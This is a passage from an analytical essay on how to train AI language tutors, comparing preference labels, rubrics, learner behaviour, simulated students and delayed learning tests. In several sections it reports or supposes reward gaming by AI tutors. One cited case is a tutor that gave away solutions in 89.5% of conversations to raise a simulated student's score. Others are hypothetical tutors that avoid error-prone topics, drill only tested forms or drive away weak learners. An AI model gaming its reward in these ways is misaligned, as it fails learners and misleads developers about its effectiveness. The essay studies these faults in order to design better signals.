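| 25% | Recast | Explicit correction | Prompt |

The recast beats the prompt in 60% of choices and the explicit correction in 65%, for an average of 62.5%. The explicit correction averages 47.5% and the prompt 40%. The reward model would therefore rank the recast first and the prompt last, even though the most learners put the prompt first and the fewest put the recast first. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count rewards broad acceptability and penalizes replies that divide people. A recast may be easy to accept because it can sound like agreement.

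Developers can look for hidden disagreement by training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed choices based on helpfulness with choices based on avoiding harm, and their method detected the conflict. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes stating the missing context. For a language tutor, that context could include the learner's level and whether she has used "went" before.

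It would be risky to skip this step and assume that beginners need answers and advanced learners need prompts. *Effectiveness of implicit negative feedback in a foreign language classroom*, which measured how well learners acquired two French past tenses, found that only the less proficient learners seemed to benefit from one kind of prompt, clarification requests such as "Sorry?" All the learners were at an early stage, so this may not hold for a wider range of levels.

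### What does a rater miss by judging one turn?

Raters usually choose between replies without seeing how the learner responds. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) argues that training on such choices rewards immediate help and penalises questions whose value only becomes clear several turns later.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) tests a remedy for a similar problem. When someone asks an ambiguous question about "football", a chatbot can guess which sport they mean or ask. The researchers suspected that raters who see only one turn favour a complete answer, even if it rests on a guess. They therefore simulated users who replied to the chatbot's question, and labelled the question by whether it led to the answer each user wanted. Models trained on these labels scored 4–5% higher than models trained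 on ordinary labels on a measure of how well their answers matched what different users meant.

This shows that looking one turn ahead can change what a model learns, but a developer would need to adapt the method for a language tutor. When asking and answering worked equally well, Zhang and colleagues favoured answering, to discourage unnecessary questions. Suppose the developer used the same rule and judged each reply by whether the learner ended up with "went". An explicit correction always supplies the word, so a prompt could at best tie, and the rule would then favour the correction. To compare the two fairly, the developer would have to check whether the learner later uses "went" without help.

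### A reward model for mathematics tutoring

In March 2026, Petukhova and Kochmar released a reward model for replies to students' mathematical mistakes. They built most of its training pairs from existing replies by human and AI tutors, which annotators had already labelled for eight features, such as whether the tutor located the mistake or revealed the answer. They converted these labels into a weighted total for each reply. Locating the mistake, giving guidance and being coherent each added up to one point, while an encouraging tone added at most 0.05. Revealing the correct answer lowered the total by only 0.125 points out of a possible 4.55. Ranking replies by these totals produced 2,979 training pairs without anyone having to choose between replies.

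For another 11,346 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote replies to make them better or worse in particular respects, such as clarity or how well they addressed the student's misunderstanding. Two annotators checked samples of these pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings.

Petukhova and Kochmar used the human choices only for testing. They expanded the set to 414 pairs by assuming that if raters preferred A to B and B to C, they would also prefer A to C. Their best model has 0.5 billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. It matched the human choice 69% of the time when trained only on the rewritten pairs, and 74% when trained on the ranked pairs combined with rewrites that identified the student's mistake better. Guessing would score 50%, and a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 64%.

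The 0.74 may be slightly too high, because Petukhova and Kochmar compared many combinations of training data on the same 414 pairs. Training on all the data gave 0.69.

The annotators did not always prefer the reply that explained more. When a student answered 99 to 6 × 9 + 2, the weighted total favoured a reply explaining that multiplication comes before addition, but the annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" A reward model can therefore learn to favour questions if its raters do. However, adding rewrites that differed mainly in whether they gave away the answer did not improve the model's accuracy, which was 0.67 with them and 0.68 without.

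None of these figures measures whether students learn more from the replies that the model scores highly. Suppose raters choose the reply that teaches more in 60% of pairs. A reward model that matches the raters 74% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, will pick the better reply in about 55% of pairs (0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.4). If the raters are right only 40% of the time, the model will be right in about 45% of pairs. Training it to match them perfectly would lower this to 40%, so a more accurate reward model could produce a worse tutor. To know whether this is a danger for corrective feedback, researchers would have to measure how often raters choose the correction that leads to more learning.

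### What if students' complaints count against the tutor?

A tutor that adapts to each student avoids some of the problems of pooling, but a student may not want what would help her most. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (October 2026), Shen, Xia and colleagues trained two versions of a tutor, one that explains things and one that asks questions. After each student reply, a router chooses which version should respond.

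The lessons covered school subjects such as biology and history, and an AI model simulated the students. Each simulated student was instructed to like either explanations or questions, and to become frustrated, rude, anxious or disengaged when the tutor used the other. The table shows the percentage of student replies that contained no objection to the tutor's last turn.

| Tutor | Students who want explanations | Students who want questions |
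|---|---|---|
| Explains | 81.9% | 68.3% |
| Asks questions | 62.3% | 84.1% |
| Switches between the two | 80.6% | 83.5% |

A separate AI judge compared whole lessons and chose the tutor that suited the student better. Under its model instructions, complaints and requests for different teaching "count against the tutor, even if it adapts afterwards".

This rule penalises a tutor for withholding an answer from someone who wants it, but not for asking questions in general, since students who like questions complain about explanations. Suppose a learner half knows "went" and the tutor says "You need the past tense." If she replies "Just tell me," the complaint counts against the tutor, even if she then remembers the word and still knows it a month later. The rule also penalises a tutor that gives a hint first and the answer only if the hint fails. This approach is sensible when the tutor doesn't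 know what the learner can recall, but giving the answer later doesn't cancel the complaint.

The judge evaluated only the finished tutors, but training used a similar signal. An AI checked whether the student had wanted the tutor to respond differently, and its instructions gave "just tell me" as an example of an objection. The question-asking version trained only with students who wanted questions, so it probably did not learn from objections to stop asking. The router is more of a concern because Shen and colleagues trained it to identify which style the student prefers. It would probably choose explanations for a student who asks to be told, even if she could have found the answer herself.

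The simulated students disliked questions because their instructions told them to, so the 62.3% figure doesn't reliably show how often real learners would object to a clear hint. Shen and colleagues also warn against treating the simulated students' satisfaction as evidence that people would learn.

### What do preference labels get right?

Preference labels still contain information that a tutor needs. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators listed factual accuracy first among their priorities, and also included clarity. Both also matter for learning, because a false explanation or a confusing hint is unlikely to teach much. Raters who know the grammar can spot these problems immediately.

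Measuring learning takes much longer. An experiment would need about 175 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.30 advantage that Lyster and Saito found for prompts over recasts. A developer can't run an experiment like that for every reply a tutor might give.

Preference labels can also cover tone, which matters if an unpleasant tutor drives learners away. Macina and colleagues trained AI mathematics tutors on how much a simulated student improved, without preference labels. The tutors more often pushed students to justify their answers but kept the original models' weaknesses in responding to students' feelings. The researchers also had to add an AI check for false statements.

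Preference labels are most useful where nearly all raters agree. Suppose 98% of raters prefer an accurate explanation to one that calls "built" a present tense verb, which gives a reward gap of 3.89. If *b* = 0.5 and the tutor was equally likely to give either explanation before tuning, the tuned tutor would give the false one about once in 2,400 replies. At the same setting, the tutor in the earlier example would still give prompts 16% of the time. A developer could therefore use preference labels to remove false, confusing or rude replies, and choose between prompts and explicit corrections on other evidence.

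## What could serve as the training signal instead?

If preference labels can't teach a tutor when to prompt, a developer could instead reward replies that fit an expert rubric, feedback that learners act on, lessons after which a simulated learner does well, or tutoring that leads real learners to do better on a later test. Only the later test measures learning gain, but it takes by far the longest to give results. A tutor can score well on any of the other three signals without teaching much.

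### An expert rubric

Yang and colleagues used a rubric to train TACT, the English tutor that 50 learners rated highest. They started with 260 lessons that two teachers gave to 13 learners by text chat, from the same collection that supplied the human replies in the 2023 competition. They labelled each teacher turn using a list of 13 strategies. Some are familiar ways to correct an error, such as flagging it, giving a hint, offering a sentence with a gap or supplying the right answer. Others, such as a brief acknowledgement or the next question, don't address errors, so the tutor can also learn to let a mistake pass. When two annotators labelled the same 20 extracts, their agreement on strategies was 0.71 out of 1.

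A small model first learned to imitate the teachers. Then it wrote eight replies to each of many moments in the lessons, and an AI judge scored them. The judge could see the real teacher's reply, the strategy labels and the rubric, all of which the researchers hid from the tutor. It rated each reply from 1 to 5 on the choice of teaching move, how much of the work it left to the learner, accuracy, tone and focus. The reward was:

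*R* = *Q* + 0.2*G* + 0.1*F* + 0.3*S* + 0.2*A* − *L* − *O*

*Q* is the average of the five ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. *G* rewards signs of the intended teaching function, *F* rewards a usable format, and *S* rewards behaviour that suits the strategy. *A* is 1 if the judge finds the reply acceptable. *L* is 1 if the reply gives the answer away or helps too much, and *O* is 1 if it is off topic or incoherent.

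Helping too much therefore lowers the score by a full point, as much as falling from the best possible ratings to the worst. In Petukhova and Kochmar's totals for mathematics tutors, revealing the answer lowered the score very little. The rubric still accepts explicit correction where the situation calls for it.

On 78 test moments from the lessons, the number of replies that helped too much fell from 27 to two. The overall score rose from 0.629 to 0.832. Imitating the teachers had raised it only to 0.663, so most of the improvement came from the reward. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy score but helped too much in 21 of the 78 cases, which suggests that knowing English well does not stop a model from giving answers away.

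However, the same AI model judged both the benchmark and the reward, using the same five criteria and the same question about over-helping. The fall to 0.026 shows that the tutor learned what this judge counts as too much help, but a teacher may count it differently. The learners' opinions are a more independent check.

| Tutor | Benchmark score for learner agency (0 to 1) | Learners' rating for self-correction (1 to 7) | Learners' overall rating (1 to 7) |
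|---|---|---|---|
| TACT | 0.801 | 5.30 | 5.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.686 | 5.38 | 5.47 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.708 | 5.48 | 5.45 |
| TACT's base model | 0.516 | 5.10 | 5.15 |

On the benchmark, TACT left learners the most room to do the work themselves, but learners rated it below both larger models for helping them correct their own errors. The differences are small, and with 50 learners they could easily be due to chance, as could TACT's overall lead of 0.07 points. Compared with its base model, TACT improved most on encouragement (0.58 points) and least on self-correction (0.20), so learners seem to have noticed the friendlier tone more than the extra thinking it required of them.

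A tutor could do well on this rubric with hints that don't work. The judge sees one reply and not what the learner does next, so "Think about the verb" might earn full marks for learner agency even if the learner has never seen "went". The strategy labels have a similar weakness, since they record what two teachers chose to do, not whether it helped. Yang and colleagues accept that next-turn quality is not the same as long-term learning, and suggest checking whether learners then repair their errors.

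### What learners do with the feedback

Learners' behaviour can show whether they understood a comment well enough to act on it. *FeedEval* uses this signal to train one of its three scoring models, which rates how helpful a comment on an essay is. Some of the training data came from university students of English who revised their essays with AI feedback. The researchers labelled the comments that students used as better than the ones they ignored.

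The resulting model agreed with English teachers about which of two comments was more helpful 86% of the time, compared with at most 62% for GPT-5.1. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with teachers, not learning. It also can't show how much the students' behaviour contributed, because the 14,000 training pairs included two kinds that weren't based on it. Some came from FEAT, whose annotators were told to rank accurate hints above accurate answers. Others paired 45 human comments with GPT-5.1's rewrites, which the researchers simply treated as better.

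*FeedEval* also reports that its highly rated comments led to better revisions, but small language models did the revising. Experts preferred the essays revised with these comments in 70% of 300 pairs. This shows a weak model can follow the comments, which is some evidence that they are clear.

Rewarding whatever feedback learners use would favour advice that is easy to follow. Suppose a student has ten minutes left to revise her essay and has received two comments, "Change 'go' to 'went'" and "Check the past tense in your second paragraph". She can deal with the first in seconds. The second takes several minutes and she may get it wrong, but it makes her practise the rule.

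Even a moderate difference in difficulty can produce lopsided labels. Suppose students use 90% of supplied corrections and 60% of hints, and the two are independent. They will use exactly one of the two in 42% of pairs, and it will be the supplied correction in 86% of those pairs (0.36 / 0.42). A reward model trained on these labels would favor supplied corrections even if hints taught more. Truscott and Hsu found that success in revision need not carry over to new writing.

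A developer could train on student behaviour that is harder to produce without learning. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI model counts only a student's meaningful attempts at a problem. For a language tutor, a better signal than revision would be whether the learner uses a corrected form, such as "went", without help in a later conversation.

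A tutor could still score well on that signal by steering the learner away from forms she gets wrong. If it asked only about her plans and opinions, for example, she might stop talking about the past and so make no errors in the past tense. To prevent this, the developer would have to count correct uses of a form as a share of the occasions that called for it, and have the tutor keep creating such occasions.

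### Rewarding a simulated learner's success

Waiting for real learners is slow, so some researchers have an AI model play the student. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor model that discussed a mathematics problem with a student model for up to 16 turns. The student model then tried the problem several times, and the share of correct answers was the tutor's reward. AI judges also read the conversation, and if any of them found that the tutor had given the solution away or taught badly, the researchers subtracted an adjustable penalty, λ, from the reward.

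The table shows results on 500 new problems. The gain is how many percentage points the student model's success rate rose after the conversation.

| Tutor | Gain | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

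With no penalty, training produced the largest gain, but the tutor nearly always gave the solution away. Training used no preference labels, so human raters are not the only reason a tutor might learn to give away answers. The student model answered the same problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in its context, so it could copy the answer. A language tutor trained this way could say "went" and be rewarded when the simulated learner repeated the word. With a low penalty, some tutors still avoided it, for example by asking "2+3=?" when that was the last step.

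Testing the simulated learner on a new sentence would prevent simple copying, but it wouldn't solve the problem if the learner doesn't learn as people do. So far, the evidence that it does is poor.

#### Do simulated learners make the right mistakes?

Language models simulating students rarely make the same errors as real students, though training them on real students' work helps. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real students had said at the same point in about 2,000 mathematics tutoring sessions. When the real student had made an error, models that were only instructed to act like a student made the same error in about 1% to 3% of cases, and models trained on the sessions did so in 5% to 8%. Nobody can predict every error a student will make, so the highest achievable score is well below 100%, but these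 figures are still very low.

Simulated students can also fail to match real students' ability. In one dataset in *HACHIMI-II* (2026), the weakest third of real students answered 74% of questions correctly and the strongest third 93%. A model that role-played them scored 50% for both groups. A simulator trained to model learners' behaviour scored 74% and 92%, so training can fix this problem.

Simulated learners also tend to know too much. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations in which teachers practised on simulated schoolchildren, each with a fixed set of misconceptions. In the subtraction lessons, two thirds of the model's departures from its role involved knowledge or methods the child was not supposed to have. The researchers selected conversations with at least one departure, so this doesn't show how often departures happen.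 When they recreated such moments with the original model, it departed from its role again 62% of the time if it saw only the teacher's question. The rate was 70% to 90% if it also saw the earlier conversation, as it would when used to train a tutor.

If a simulated learner knew too much, prompts would look more effective than they are. One that knows "went" while playing a beginner will produce it after any hint, so the tutor would never learn that a real beginner needs to be told the correct form.

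#### Do they respond to the content of feedback?

Real learners often miss a recast or misunderstand a hint. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether the content of feedback affects how simulated students respond. Each of seven models played a student who had made a mathematical error, then received feedback that addressed the error, feedback about a different error, or only a statement that the answer was wrong.

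The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, corrected its answer 96%, 94% and 93% of the time on one set of arithmetic problems. It seems to have solved the problem again from scratch whenever it was told that something was wrong. Training a tutor on such a student would barely favor "You need the past tense" over "Sorry?", although real learners react to them very differently.

Do and colleagues reduced the fault with further training. Their score was the rate of correction after relevant feedback minus the average rate after the other two kinds. Training on examples of students who kept their errors until someone addressed them raised one small model's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a set of real exam questions. But the researchers decided in advance that a good simulated student should ignore vague feedback. Some real learners do correct themselves when they hear "Sorry?",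 and a useful simulator would need to predict which ones.

#### Do they forget?

The usual simulated student can't forget the way people do, because its underlying model doesn't change during the lesson. It has access to every word while the conversation is in its input and retains nothing once the conversation is removed. A delayed test would therefore need a separate model of what people remember after several weeks, and the tutor would learn whatever assumptions about prompts and recasts were built into that model.

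Researchers have begun to simulate learning over longer periods. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed simulated learners through a year of weekly lessons and regular tests. A model with no assigned personality behaved like a "diligent but brittle Surface Learner", which did the work without understanding it well enough to generalise. A 2025 review, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, lists misconceptions and memory among the things current models struggle to reproduce.

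#### Simulators trained on learners' writing

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained student simulators on real records from chess, mathematics and second language English writing. For writing, they pooled essays and teachers' corrections from 200 learners, then adapted the simulator to each of 15 other learners. It matched a learner's pattern of errors a little better than GPT-5.4 (0.56 against 0.51). It also produced the right correction slightly more often after reading a teacher's feedback (64% against 60%).

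The second figure is seriously limited as a measure of realism because *StudentSim* counts a simulator as responsive when it reaches the correct form, whether or not the real learner did. A simulator that reached the correct form after every correction would get a perfect score but be useless for finding out which corrections learners misunderstand.

Even so, the approach produced a better-rated tutor in chess. One version of the tutor was rewarded when the trained simulator chose a better move after its advice, with deductions for misdescribing the board or using the wrong teaching style. Competitive players judged 90.5% of its replies free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training. They also rated its guidance higher (3.31 out of 5 against 2.99). A third version, rewarded for the success of a student played by GPT-5.4, was less accurate than the untrained one, with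 71.6% of its replies judged free of such errors. But only the first version had the deductions for errors and style, so the simulator may not explain all of the improvement. The players also rated only the advice, not whether anyone's chess improved.

### Testing real learners later

The most direct approach is to assign learners at random to different feedback, test them some weeks later on sentences they haven't seen, and use the scores as the tutor's reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call a delayed test the true measure of learning, but leave it to future work. The delay matters because a reward based on the next day's test would not have reflected the advantage of feedback like "you need past tense" in the New Zealand experiment.

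To detect the advantage of about 0.3 that prompts seem to have over recasts, a trial would need about 175 learners in each group. That figure comes from the usual formula for two equal groups:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of learners in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. With *d* = 0.3, *n* is 15.68 / 0.09, or just under 175. That means 350 learners would have to finish the trial, so it would have to start with nearly 440 if one in five dropped out. If the true difference were only 0.15, the trial would need four times as many learners.

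The number of learners needed depends heavily on the trial's design. If a trial assigned whole classes of 20, and differences between classes accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, it would need about 2.9 times as many learners, or roughly 1,000. A trial of an AI tutor can avoid this increase by assigning each learner separately. Adjusting for a pretest that correlates 0.7 with the final test would then cut the number needed to about 90 per group.

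An even better design would give each learner prompts for some forms and recasts for others. If learners' scores on the two sets of forms correlated at 0.5, about 88 learners would be enough in total. But the two kinds of feedback may affect each other, since a learner who gets used to prompts might start to notice recasts too.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Yang and colleagues paid each learner US$10 for about 40 minutes, or $500 for all 50. At the same rate, 350 learners who each spent four hours on lessons and tests would cost $21,000, but the developer would wait weeks to answer one question about two kinds of feedback. A tutor most needs information such as whether the advantage of prompts is larger for advanced learners than for beginners, and the developer would need about 1,400 learners to detect a difference of 0.3.

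Individual results are also very noisy. If prompts are better than recasts by 0.3 standard deviations on average and scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen learner who received prompts will outscore one who received recasts only 58% of the time. A developer couldn't trust one learner's result as a label for one reply, but she could use a whole trial to train a model that predicts later scores from the learner's level, the type of error and the correction. She could then use the model to reward thousands of replies without waiting for more test scores, although its predictions would be unreliable for learners and errors unlike those in the trial.

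A tutor could exploit delayed tests as well. If the tests always covered the past tense, it could drill the past tense and neglect everything else. It could also raise the average score by driving away weaker learners, unless the developer tested everyone who started.

Learning doesn't always reduce errors right away, either. Šekrst and Kovačić note that learners pass through transitional stages, often over long periods, before reaching the standard form. A learner who has just grasped the "-ed" rule may say "goed" where she used to say "went". Her progress would look like a loss on a test given at that moment, so a trial should also test regular verbs and, if possible, repeat the test later.

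### Combining the signals

Since preference and learning have different faults as training signals, a developer could use both. Knowledgeable raters would first rule out bad replies, and the tutor would then choose whichever remaining reply leads to the most learning. Raters' preferences among the acceptable replies would not affect the choice.

The chess results show why a minimum standard is worth having. Rewarding advice that helped GPT-5.4 succeed produced a tutor that made more factual errors, so a student's improvement evidently doesn't guarantee that the explanation was true. *StudentSim* dealt with this by multiplying the reward for better moves by the scores for accuracy and style, so a tutor that misdescribes the board gets little reward, however well the simulated student plays.

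A strict standard may make the tutor less effective. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a version in which any objection from a judge cancelled the reward for the student's success. That tutor gave the solution away in 5.3% of conversations and raised the success rate by 12.6 points. With the adjustable penalty at λ = 1.5, the tutor gave the solution away about as often (5.4%) but raised the success rate by 21.2 points. Each version was trained only once, so this is weak evidence for keeping the standard narrow.

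A good rule for a language tutor might be that the learner can always get the answer by asking. "Never supply the form" would be too broad, because beginners need to hear forms such as "went" from someone. "Never annoy the learner" would also be too broad, because it would rule out many useful hints. The developer would also need to check how many learners keep practising, since a later test can't be used to reward a tutor that learners have stopped using.

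### Changing what raters see and what they answer

Developers will go on collecting ratings because it is quick, but some simple changes could make the ratings more informative about learning. Raters and reward models both need information about the learner's level and what she has used correctly before. Without it, they can't distinguish a hint that would help her from one that would only frustrate her. The replies being compared should also be equally tidy and similar in length.

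The question raters are asked matters at least as much. If asked "Which reply is better?", raters may mix accuracy, kindness and their own memories of school. They could instead be asked separately whether the reply is true, whether this learner would understand it, and whether she could answer it. Learners could say which reply they enjoyed and, separately, which they thought taught them more, since the two answers differed for some of the people who tried *AI Twin*. Raters should also be able to answer "it depends on the learner", because a forced choice would hide that judgment.

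Raters could also make predictions that someone can check. A teacher would estimate the chance that this learner will say "went" correctly in two weeks, instead of choosing a favourite reply. The developer could test a sample of learners and give more weight to the teachers whose estimates proved accurate. This would need far fewer tests than measuring the effect of every reply. However, teachers might predict well because they can spot strong learners, even if they are no better than anyone else at spotting good corrections. To separate the two skills, they would have to predict the same learner's results under each kind of feedback, and the tutor would then choose one kind at random.

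Testing raters against past experiments would cost even less. A developer could show raters the feedback that two groups received in a published study, describe the learners and ask which group did better on the delayed test. A few dozen studies would show whether teachers, learners or AI judges do better than guessing, provided the studies weren't in the AI judges' training data. If none of them do, collecting more of their opinions won't help her decide when a tutor should prompt the learner.
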